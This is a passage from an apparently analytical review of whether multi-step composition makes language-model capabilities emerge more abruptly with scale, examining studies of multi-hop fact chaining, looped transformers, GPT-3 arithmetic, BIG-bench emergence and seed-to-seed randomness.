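Longer training does not fix some failures. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the single facts out of all the composed training examples. The network learned these facts individually but could not chain them even after two million steps. It had stored them in its lower layers, and nothing in training required it to copy them to the upper layers, where the second lookup takes place.

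Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same failure in models trained on ordinary sentences. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and then taught them to answer questions. The models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but about 1% of two-hop and three-hop questions, which is no better than guessing. On held-out people, two-hop accuracy was 1% for models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters.

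The product formula fails completely here. In one test, the models named a person's friend correctly 86% of the time and a person's birthday 92% of the time. Multiplying the two predicts 79% accuracy at naming the friend's birthday. The formula applies only if a model can pass the result of one step on to the next, which these models had not learned to do.

Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop sentences, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford," to the training text for half of the people. The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy to 76% on new questions about people in that half, but accuracy for the other half stayed at 1–2%. Sentences that also named the friend did not help on their own, probably because the model could then learn the friend's birthplace without making the first hop. Training on two-hop sentences did not improve three-hop accuracy, which stayed at 1–2%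 for everyone.

Changing how the training data presents individual facts can remove the failure, at least for two hops. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network on a similar task. They included each individual fact a second time with a meaningless token in front, which moved the fact to the position of the second hop in a two-hop question. After a delay, the network learned to chain even the facts that had never appeared in a composed example.

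The network failed when only the held-out facts appeared in the new format, and also when the training data contained no composed examples. The familiar facts in the new format apparently connect the held-out facts to what the network has learned about chaining. With ten times as many entities and relations, accuracy still hadn't reached 100% when training ended. Venuto and Venuto did not test longer chains.

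A network can learn "a leads to b" and "b leads to c" without treating b as the same thing when it is an output and when it is an input. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) therefore added examples, which they call an identity bridge, in which the network only had to repeat b. With one kind of first-hop relation, networks then answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly, although they had trained on none. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine.

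But the networks did not make two hops. A one-layer model that only added up the contributions of the words in the question, ignoring their order, also succeeded. In that model, b raises the scores of both b and c as answers, and a must raise the score of b. Because training tends to reuse patterns, a comes to raise the score of c as well. The second relation raises the scores of all possible final answers, so c scores highest. By the usual count these questions have k = 2, but a direct link from a to c is enough to answer them. When Venuto and Venuto tried an adapted version with 20 relations at each hop and no composed examples, two-hop accuracy stayed at zero.

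### Using the same layers more than once

If the trouble is that facts sit in the wrong layers, one solution is to run the same layers repeatedly, so that a fact stored once is available at every hop. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested such looped networks, also called recurrent-depth transformers, on two-hop questions about facts that had never appeared in a chain. An ordinary eight-layer network failed, but a block of four layers that ran twice eventually succeeded. It first memorised the training data, then combined familiar facts, and only much later combined the facts it had never seen in a chain. Running the block four times cut the training needed to reach this last stage from about 7,000 passes through the data to 2,000.

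In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), looping helped with held-out facts but did not bring perfect accuracy. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), an ordinary network and two looped ones each answered at most 1.2% of questions about such facts. These networks were trained on only two to four composed sentences for each fact, compared with about seven in the experiment by Kohli and colleagues, so a shortage of composed examples may explain the difference.

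Zhang and Chen then built looped networks that feed the bridge entity back in as if it were a word of the question. Two of the three versions answered almost all the questions when they trained only on predicting the answers. When trained to predict every word, as language models are, the best version peaked at an average of 78% and then got worse, although it could still recall both facts. Delayed generalisation can therefore reverse, so testing only a single late checkpoint may miss it.

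Kohli and colleagues also trained looped networks on much longer chains, using a curriculum that added a depth whenever accuracy on the previous one reached 95%. A four-layer block learned chains of up to 13 hops when it ran six times and up to 16 when it ran eight times. An ordinary 24-layer network, which does as much computation as six runs of the block, could not learn chains as long.

A shortcut inflated the first results. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to solve chains of 80, but activation patching on a 60-hop question showed that the answer depended almost entirely on the last few relations. The shortcut worked because long chains tend to converge in a randomly generated set of facts. If each of 200 people has a randomly chosen boss, only about 126 people are bosses, and about 94 are bosses of bosses. After enough steps, nearly every starting person leads to the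 same few answers. The researchers removed the shortcut by making each relation a one-to-one pairing, so that different starting people always led to different answers.

The four-hop dataset of Yao and colleagues also has randomly chosen relations. By the same arithmetic, a given sequence of four relations leads to only about 31 of the 100 people on the top level. This may be why accuracy rose slowly to 6% before the jump. It casts little doubt on the jump itself, because patching showed that the successful network relied on the people along the chain.

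With the shortcut gone, one of the looped networks took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops. Each additional hop, up to 22, then took about 8,000 steps or fewer, so going from four hops to 19 lengthened training by at most about 0.04 decades. Each depth had the same number of training questions, 15,000, so the exponential growth in data that Yao and colleagues found does not apply to every network and training method. But the curriculum introduced each depth only after the network had mastered the one before, so the experiment cannot show how long it would take to learn 19 hops directly.

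## Multi-digit arithmetic across model sizes

Researchers can choose every fact and chain used to train a small transformer, but they have much less control over what a large language model learns from its training text. They therefore need a task whose length they can vary after training. Addition works well because each extra digit adds one column to the sum without changing the wording of the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports the best-known results, which cover eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

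### GPT-3 from two digits to five

OpenAI's researchers generated 2,000 random problems for each length. In the main test, the prompt contained 50 solved examples followed by a question such as "What is 98 plus 45?" The model had to answer without writing out any working, and only the exact number counted as correct.

| Parameters | Two digits, measured (%) | Three digits, predicted (%) | Three digits, measured (%) |
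|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 4.1 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 41 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 100 | 80.4 |

The predictions use p<sup>k</sup>, counting each column as one step. The square root of a model's two-digit accuracy gives its accuracy on a single column, and the cube of that gives the prediction for three columns. The formula overestimates three-digit accuracy for every model, by a factor of about two for the smallest and nearly five for the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

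The largest model scored 25.5% on four-digit sums and between 9% and 10% on five-digit sums. The 13-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 10% at either length. The next table shows the largest model's predicted accuracy at each length, calculated from its accuracy at one other length.

| Digits | Measured (%) | Predicted from two digits (%) | Predicted from three digits (%) | Predicted from four digits (%) |
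|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100 | – | 86 | 50 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 100 | – | 36 |
| 4 | 25.5 | 100 | 75 | – |
| 5 | 9–10 | 100 | 70 | 18 |

No single column accuracy fits the scores at all four lengths. The scores imply about 93% per column for three digits, 71% for four and 62% for five. A perfect two-digit score is a poor basis for prediction, but the formula also fails when that score is below 100%. Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest model got 76.9% of two-digit sums right, which predicts 67% for three digits and 59% for four. It actually scored 34.2% on three digits and 4.0% on four.

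From three digits onwards, each extra digit cut the largest model's accuracy to roughly a third of its previous value. These scores do not fit p<sup>k</sup>, because with p at about a third, the three-digit score would have been about 4% instead of 80%. The formula also requires accuracy to start from 100% at zero steps, so a geometric fall with length is not enough to confirm it.

Longer numbers may be harder in every column because models see them less often. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), arithmetic accuracy correlates strongly with how often the numbers occur in text. Memorised sums cannot explain much of the three-digit score, since OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17.

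They also noticed that wrong answers often lacked a carried 1. A model that added every column correctly but never carried would get about 55% of two-digit sums right, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits sum to less than 10. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%. The match may be a coincidence, because the same error would give about 30% on three-digit sums, where this model scored only 8.4%.

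### Later, but not clearly more abrupt

Accuracy on longer sums improved at larger model sizes. Two-digit accuracy passed 10% between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Three- and four-digit accuracy passed 10% between 13 and 175 billion, and five-digit accuracy was still approaching it at 175 billion.

The transition widths are much less certain. Two-digit accuracy reached 90% somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the transition's width could be anything from 0.3 to 1.8 decades. Accuracy on longer sums never reached 90%, and most or all of the observed rise occurred between the two largest models, one of which is more than thirteen times the size of the other. Three-digit accuracy could have jumped at a single point between those sizes or climbed steadily from one to the other.

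The steepest gain between neighbouring models, per tenfold increase in model size, was about 151 percentage points for two-digit sums, 64 for three-digit sums and at most 23 for four-digit sums. The comparison is unfair to longer sums because the two-digit gain comes from two models close in size, while the others are averages over one wide gap in size. Accuracy on longer sums may have risen much more steeply somewhere within that gap.

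BIG-bench's breakthroughness score gives the opposite ranking, with about 33 for two-digit sums and 321 for three-digit sums. Most of that difference arises because the small models score near zero on three-digit sums, which inflates this measure.

On a plot of log(−log Q) against log model size, the lines for two-digit and three-digit sums are almost flat up to 6.7 billion parameters and then fall steeply, so accuracy at both lengths accelerates by Hu and colleagues' definition. But between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the two-digit line falls about twice as steeply as the three-digit line. The slopes would be equal if a third column only added another copy of the same step loss.

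Joining neighbouring points on this plot with straight lines, and extending the three-digit line beyond 175 billion parameters, gives estimated transition widths of at most 0.9 decades for two digits and about 1.4 for three. Both estimates depend on how performance changed between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so they do not establish that longer sums improve less abruptly, but they do mean that GPT-3's results don't support the claim that longer sums improve more abruptly.

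### Scoring digits instead of whole sums

To rescore GPT-3's arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples.

Under exact match, the jumps appeared on answers of four or five digits. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance made the jumps disappear. This metric counts the fewest insertions, deletions or replacements of tokens needed to turn the model's answer into the right one.

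Schaeffer and colleagues also compared answers of one to five digits. Edit distance grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. On enlarged test sets, which could measure very low accuracies, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with length. They present this as confirmation of their model, in which the accuracy of an answer is the product of the accuracies of its tokens. But they acknowledge that errors are not independent and that the error rate per token is not constant. In OpenAI's results, for example, the implied error rate per column rose from almost nothing on two-digit sums to nearly 40% on five-digit sums.

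This experiment also cannot show whether longer answers improve more abruptly. Leaving out the 13-billion-parameter model widens the size gap between the two largest models to a factor of 26. Edit distance looks smooth across the four points, but it could bend between them.

Lubana and colleagues object that edit distance ignores the structure of the task. In their example, 10 + 11 = 21, the wrong answers 22 and 11 get the same score because each has one wrong digit, even though 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. They argue that an error in the leading digit should count for more, and that a continuous score is unlikely to measure progress towards learning a task if it ignores the task's structure.

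The example is sound, although numerical closeness isn't always the right standard either. A model that follows the column method but drops one carry can be off by a thousand. The more serious problem for the question of depth is that a model can get partial credit without adding. It can often guess the first digit of a long sum from the rough size of the numbers, and random guesses at the other digits will be right about a tenth of the time. Gradual improvement in edit distance could therefore come partly from better estimation rather than better column arithmetic.

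### Digits and steps are different units

GPT-3's accuracy differed between arithmetic problems of the same length. The largest model solved 94.2% of three-digit subtractions but about 80% of three-digit additions. It solved only 21.3% of problems such as 9 × (7 + 5), which use single digits but require the result of one operation before the next can start. These scores suggest that adding a dependent operation can lower accuracy far more than adding a digit, even though both can be counted as steps.

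Sums of equal length can differ in depth, depending on how far their carries travel. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that small changes to the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the model answers without any randomness. Some errors therefore depend on the particular numbers, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed chance of error per column.

Tokenisation, the way a model's vocabulary splits text into pieces, also changes the count. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have tokens for multi-digit numbers such as 147, while Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits. A three-digit sum may therefore need one output token in one model and three in another. Older vocabularies split long numbers in unpredictable places, and *Language Model Behavior* gives this as one reason GPT-3 was weak on them.

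However, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models process different digit positions along separate internal pathways even when an entire number is one token. The number of tokens in the answer can therefore understate the number of parts the model has to compute.

How much changing the format helps depends on training. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on arithmetic with every number split into its digits. The model learned to add and subtract, whereas a version trained on ordinary numbers did very poorly with four and five digits. But when the researchers described the same split to GPT-3 in a prompt, without further training, it did worse than in OpenAI's original results. The columns are the same in each case, so k does not explain these differences.

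Digit order matters too. Some researchers train models to write the units digit first. Each carry then depends only on columns the model has already written. This shortens the chain of steps needed for each digit, even though the numbers are the same length.

### Multiplication

In multiplication, the number of steps grows faster than the number of digits. Dziri and colleagues illustrate their computation graphs with 7 × 49. Long multiplication starts with 7 × 9 = 63, keeps the 3 and carries the 6. It then computes 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes the 3 after the 34 to give 343. The longest chain of steps runs from 63 through the carried 6 and 34 to the answer, while 7 × 4 can be computed at any time before the carry is added.

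Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products (four for two-digit numbers, 25 for five-digit numbers), followed by additions. The products do not depend on one another, so much of the extra work for longer numbers can happen in parallel, and the longest chain of dependent steps grows more slowly than the total number of steps.

GPT-3 was much less accurate at multiplying numbers than at adding numbers of the same length. On two-digit multiplication, accuracy was 6.1% with 6.7 billion parameters, 7.1% with 13 billion and 29.2% with 175 billion. Accuracy began to rise at a larger model size than it did for two-digit addition, but it was still too low in the largest model to show how abrupt the full rise would be.

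Graph depth also doesn't predict which digits of a product are difficult. The last digit of 68 × 52 depends only on 8 × 2, so it is the shallowest digit of the answer. Computing the first digit exactly can require carries from all the other columns. Yet the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes research in which models got first digits right but failed on last digits. A model can get the first digit by estimating, since 70 × 50 is 3,500 and the exact answer is 3,536.

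The same survey describes evidence that models match superficial patterns instead of carrying out an algorithm, and that they do worst on the middle digits of a product. Those digits depend on more partial results than the others. When both numbers have five digits, the units column receives one single-digit product and the middle column receives five. If a model estimates the leading digits and recognises familiar combinations elsewhere, its success does not depend on the steps in the textbook graph, and p<sup>k</sup> does not describe what it does for any k.

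### Digits and operations in newer models

Models much smaller than GPT-3 now add short numbers almost perfectly. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Llama 3 8B got 100% of a set of simple additions right, and Gemma 2 9B got 98.5%, without training aimed specifically at arithmetic. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale across model generations because developers have also changed the training data and methods.

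Newer models make errors mainly on longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Most models made noticeable errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code. By the product formula, even 90% accuracy on 20-digit sums requires about 99.5% accuracy per column, far above the 62% implied for GPT-3 on five-digit sums.

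Extended written reasoning matters more for multiplication than for addition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did very well on addition with or without lengthy reasoning, but none scored above 60% on multiplication without it. Multiplication scores improved only when models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. The score measures how close an answer is to the correct number, not the share of exact answers, so it cannot be compared with GPT-3's results.

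In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) varied the number of digits and the number of operations separately. They wrote 2,000 word problems, 100 for each combination of three to six digits and two to six operations. Problems with the same number of operations used the same arithmetic structures at every digit length, with different numbers.

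The experiments compared solutions written in ordinary language with short programs that were written in the programming language Lean and then run by a computer. Three Qwen3 models were fine-tuned on each format, and two larger models were tested with a single solved example. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each added digit or operation.

| Model | Digit, written steps | Operation, written steps | Digit, Lean | Operation, Lean |
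|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −4.1 | −19.4 | −2.8 | −21.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.9 | −16.9 | −2.1 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.1 | −11.4 | +0.8 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.5 | −4.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −16.7 | −8.0 | +0.4 | −1.6 |

When the three small models wrote out their steps, an extra operation reduced their accuracy more than an extra digit did. The table exaggerates the difference because the operation figures cover only problems with two to four operations, while the digit figures include harder problems on which small models already scored close to zero. On the problems with two to four operations alone, an extra operation still reduced accuracy about two to four times as much as an extra digit. For Qwen3.5-27B, an extra digit had the larger effect. On six-operation problems, its accuracy dropped from 82% with four digits to 31% with five. Neither the number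 of operations nor the number of digits is a general measure of difficulty, even among models that all write out their steps.

Lean removes most of the difficulty that extra digits add because the computer does the calculations. The model still has to work out which operations to perform and in what order, so this condition comes closer to isolating composition. Liu and Ran measured how accuracy changes with problem difficulty, but their scores can also be compared across model sizes. The next table shows accuracy on six-digit problems for the Qwen3 models before fine-tuning, with one solved example in the prompt. The second column follows from how the researchers built the problems.

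| Operations | Longest chain | 0.6B, Lean (%) | 1.7B, Lean (%) | 8B, Lean (%) | 8B, written steps (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 53 | 89 | 98 | 68 |
| 3 | 2 | 43 | 87 | 98 | 50 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 68 | 97 | 47 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 51 | 93 | 21 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 42 | 85 | 12 |

When problems went from three operations to four, the longest chain grew to three, but the 8B model's accuracy with written steps fell by only three points. When they went from four operations to five, the longest chain stayed at three and accuracy fell by 26 points. The total number of operations therefore predicts accuracy better here than depth does. The wording may also have lowered accuracy, because problems with five or six operations describe separate branches of a story before combining them.

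With Lean, problems with more operations clearly needed larger models. If the loss on each kind of problem follows a power law between the smallest and largest model, the transition widths for two to six operations are about 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 decades. The steepest gains between neighbouring models, from 80 to 106 points per decade, show no consistent trend either. On these figures, adding operations delays the improvement but leaves it about as abrupt.

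This is better evidence than GPT-3's sums, because accuracy covers most of the range from low to high and the models are closer in size. But it comes from only three models, with 100 problems per score, and more than a quarter of the smallest model's programs failed to run. The chains are also at most three operations long, so the effect of much greater depth remains untested.

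## Step counts and sudden gains across benchmarks

Arithmetic results cover only a few problem lengths and model sizes. Benchmark suites with hundreds of tasks allow a broader comparison. If depth makes improvement more abrupt, accuracy should jump mainly on tasks with more steps.

### Gradual and sudden improvement in BIG-bench

BIG-bench separates sudden from gradual improvement with the breakthroughness score and a second score, linearity. Linearity uses the mean of the squared changes between neighbouring models instead of the median, so a single large jump lowers it. Five models that score 1%, 1%, 1%, 8% and 80% get about 16 for breakthroughness but only 2.2 for linearity. If their scores rose from 1% to 80% in equal steps, both measures would be 4.

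One of the suite's 450 contributors summarises the results in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024). Performance improved gradually and predictably on tasks that rely on knowledge or memorisation. Breakthroughs occurred on tasks that require several steps or components, or that use brittle metrics, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

This observation supports the idea that depth causes jumps, but it doesn't separate depth from other properties that often accompany it. A long calculation usually has a long answer, so strict marking could produce the jump even if depth had no effect. The observation also concerns kinds of tasks rather than numbers of steps. BIG-bench contributors could label their tasks with the keyword "multi-step", but the keyword doesn't distinguish a task with two steps from one with ten.

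Wei and colleagues found that on three tasks with written answers, the jumps remained under every metric that BIG-bench provides, including some that give partial credit. They also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. On all six emergent tasks they examined, this loss fell even among small models whose scores were no better than chance, but it did not show where the scores would start to rise.

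Wei and colleagues then sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They listed 67 as emergent, 42 of which no model could do until PaLM. The keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, and Wei and colleagues found no clear trend overall.

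The "multi-step" keyword stood out instead for its many flat tasks, on which no model did better than chance. Simple arithmetic, for example, improved smoothly, while a task called multistep arithmetic stayed flat. We would expect this if depth delays improvement, but it is weak evidence about abruptness, because performance on a flat task might later rise either steeply or slowly. The categories are also coarse, most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks, and a rise that began with PaLM could include at most three model sizes.

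Sudden gains in BIG-bench are more predictable than the word "emergent" suggests. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 results from six model families and trained a small neural network to predict held-out scores from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The network explained 94% of the variation in scores on the tasks that Wei and colleagues call emergent and 95% on the others. Modified arithmetic, which has a high breakthroughness score, was among the most predictable tasks.

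The test was fairly easy, because the training data often included the same model on the same task with one more or one fewer solved example. When Ye and colleagues held out whole model families and whole tasks together, the share of variance explained fell to 86%. The number of steps was not an input, so these results can't show whether depth helps predict a jump.

### A Korean benchmark graded step by step

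*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) introduced HRMCR, a benchmark with a worked solution for every question. Half of it consists of 50 date problems with five steps each. In a typical problem, someone hears "the day before yesterday was my birthday" on Korean Foundation Day in 1993, and the task is to find the lunar date three days after that birthday. Solving it requires identifying the year, recalling that the holiday falls on 3 October, going back two days, adding three and converting the result to the lunar calendar.

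The other half consists of 50 zodiac problems with up to seven steps. The model works out people's ages from clues such as how politely they speak to each other, then names the zodiac animal for one person's year of birth.

Son and colleagues tested 20 models. They used GPT-4o to check each response against the worked solution and identify the first wrong step in any response with a wrong answer. The best model, o1, averaged 45% over the two halves of the benchmark. GPT-4o was second with 30%, and most of the smaller models scored zero.

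The paper reports near-zero scores below 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs of training compute and a sharp rise above that, but this threshold doesn't match its other figures. The paper also reports that the rise starts with Qwen2.5-14B, which was trained with about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs by the paper's own formula (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens). Qwen2.5-72B was trained with about 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, well below the stated threshold, and averaged 12%.

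To find out whether the steps also improved suddenly, Son and colleagues plotted the score at each step against the logarithm of training compute. They fitted a straight line to all but the five best-performing models and used it to predict the scores of those five. In both halves of the benchmark, the line predicted the scores well at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. They concluded that the jump may come from errors that accumulate over the steps rather than from a new ability.

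The step scores appear to be cumulative, since the judge recorded only the first failure and no model's score ever rises from one step to the next. The paper's explanation would work if each intermediate score instead measured one step alone and only the final score required every step to be right. In that case, multiplying o1's six intermediate zodiac scores would predict that it gets at most 15% of the problems right, but it got 56%.

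If the scores are cumulative, accumulated errors should bend the curves long before the last step. Suppose that five evenly spaced models have step accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. A straight line fitted to the cumulative scores of the weakest three underestimates the strongest model's score by 8 percentage points after two steps, 17 after three, 29 after five, 32 after six and 33 after seven. Because almost all of the deviation is present before the seventh step, a line that fits for six steps and fails at the seventh suggests that the seventh step differs from the others.

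Cumulative scores also make it possible to calculate how often a model got the last step right after getting all the earlier steps right. The table gives this rate for some of the models on the zodiac problems.

| Model | Right up to the last step (%) | Final answer right (%) | Success on the last step (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EXAONE 3.5-32B | 22 | 2 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | 12 | 43 |
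| Qwen2.5-32B | 28 | 16 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28 | 20 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 32 | 100 |
| o1 | 56 | 56 | 100 |

The three largest Qwen models got the same share of problems right up to the last step, so all of the improvement among them came from that step. Son and colleagues describe it as simple division. But in their printed example, the clues leave two possible ages, so the correct answer is two animals, and a model that names only one may fail there. On the date problems, the last step is converting the date to the lunar calendar. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 80% of the cases where it reached that step, and Qwen2.5-72B in 13%.

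These percentages are rough, since 28% of 50 problems is only 14, but they suggest that a difficult last step explains much of the jump, rather than the number of steps before it. They also mean that the straight lines in the paper do not show how the accuracy of a single step changes with scale. The lines are therefore not good evidence that this accuracy improves linearly, a pattern under which greater depth would make a transition sharper.

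The choice of models makes the failure at the last step look more dramatic. Son and colleagues left the best performers out of the fit, so the line for the final answer is fitted mostly to models that scored near zero and almost inevitably underpredicts the best performers' scores. The five highest average scores belong to o1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while 14 of the other 15 models come from the Qwen, Llama and EXAONE families. Differences in training could therefore explain part of the gap.

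Within the Qwen2.5 family, whose models all trained on 18 trillion tokens, accuracy on the zodiac problems was 0% up to 7 billion parameters, then 12%, 16% and 20% at the next three sizes. The rise after 12% was gradual, and the jump from 0% to 12% may be less sudden than it looks, because a model with a true accuracy of 5% would fail all 50 problems about 8% of the time.

### Parts before wholes

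HRMCR compares finished models, while Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked performance on tasks and their parts during training. They used open models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 projects with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Their 53 simple tasks included turning "run" into "running" and putting a word in capitals. Another 38 tasks combined such operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

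The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that skills emerge in a stable order, with parts coming before the tasks that combine them. In a test using about 20 checkpoints per model, a task counted as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. The order was similar across models, with a rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) averaging 0.81 over 45 pairs. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late.

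This consistency depends on a fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead set the threshold at 80% of each model's best score on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.50. They suggest that a weak model can reach a large share of its best score while still doing poorly at the task.

In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. The paper does not explain how 38 combined tasks give 76 cases. Multiplying the parts' success rates would be enough to produce this order. If a combined task succeeds only when both parts do, its accuracy cannot exceed that of the weaker part, so it cannot pass 80% before both parts do. With two equally reliable and independent parts, each has to reach about 89% before the combination reaches 80%.

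The 22 exceptions are therefore more surprising than the rule. In 19, the combined task emerged before one of its parts, and in the other three, before both. All three involve giving a first letter, a task that used whole sentences on its own, such as "the cat went up the tree", but single words in the combined versions. Translation may also have made the combined task easier, because the answer is shorter. To translate "hello" into French and give the first letter, a model only has to produce "b", whereas the translation task requires all of "bonjour", so a task designed to have more steps can still be easier than one of its parts.

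Some of the agreement may also come from how unlearned tasks were ranked. The models hardly ever learned combinations that involve spelling a word backwards. When Liu and colleagues compared the order between models, they placed all tasks that never passed the threshold together at the end. If they did the same when comparing combined tasks with their parts, a combined task that a model never learned would count as coming after its parts.

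Whatever the right step count is, it concerns the order in which tasks pass 80%, not how sharply each one improves. Liu and colleagues deliberately set sharpness aside. Passing 80% is a single point on a task's curve, so two tasks could both reach it after 500 billion tokens even if one had climbed from 10% over the last 50 billion and the other over the last 400 billion.

One could measure the widths of these curves from the same checkpoints, but the tasks would allow little comparison between depths. Only four of the combined tasks chain three operations, and all four include spelling a word backwards, so their accuracy probably stayed too low to have a measurable transition.

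Another result suggests that combining skills requires learning something beyond the individual skills. Liu and colleagues predicted each combined task's training curve from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations in the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. However, this also excluded the tasks most similar in format, which alone could have worsened the predictions.

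### Runs that learn and runs that do not

A scaling curve usually includes one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

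At many network sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, but the most common result jumped once successful runs became the majority. Strict scoring does not explain the two groups, since they remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the loss.

When a curve has only one run per model size, luck can therefore determine where it jumps. Suppose that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success, even though the probability of success rises steadily.

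Averaging over runs usually smooths the curve, but an average can also jump. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions and varied the share of training sentences that favoured the correct grammatical rule. At 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to 80%. Individual runs had either applied the wrong rule and scored 0%, or scored 80–100%.

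No addition network succeeded below a minimum size, and successful runs appeared suddenly once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. This fits the idea that some tasks need a minimum capacity. But networks had to be well above that minimum before most runs succeeded, so the size at which a published curve jumps may greatly overstate how large a model has to be.

Larger models can show the same split on tasks that are not chains. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while others had learned it and scored 25% or more. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version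 learned the format.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in the timing of learning. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. On a test of continuing a repeated sequence, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, while all runs with 160 or 410 million parameters did. The probability of the right answer jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. The jump came at a different time in each run, and earlier on average in larger models.

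The jumps coincided with changes in what the attention heads attended to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, most of the new ability appeared. Continuing a repeated sequence required two patterns together, one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to copy. A task that looks like a single step can therefore depend on a combination of attention patterns.

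But a jump can occur without a combination. Baherwani and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on 16 sparse parity tasks, similar to those in the earlier toy model. The network learned the tasks suddenly and at different times, although none depended on another.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tracked Meta's OPT models on BIG-bench tasks, including six that showed breakthroughs when only the finished models were compared. During training, accuracy on those six tasks fluctuated but generally grew smoothly. This is compatible with the results from Baherwani and colleagues, who mainly tracked one question at a time. A benchmark score averages over many questions, which can smooth out sudden gains that occur at different moments.

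None of the experiments with many seeds varied the number of dependent steps while keeping the rest of the task the same. They do show that comparing a shallow task with a deep one could mislead if there is only one run per model size, because chance alone could make improvement on either task look more abrupt.

### A shared threshold in training loss

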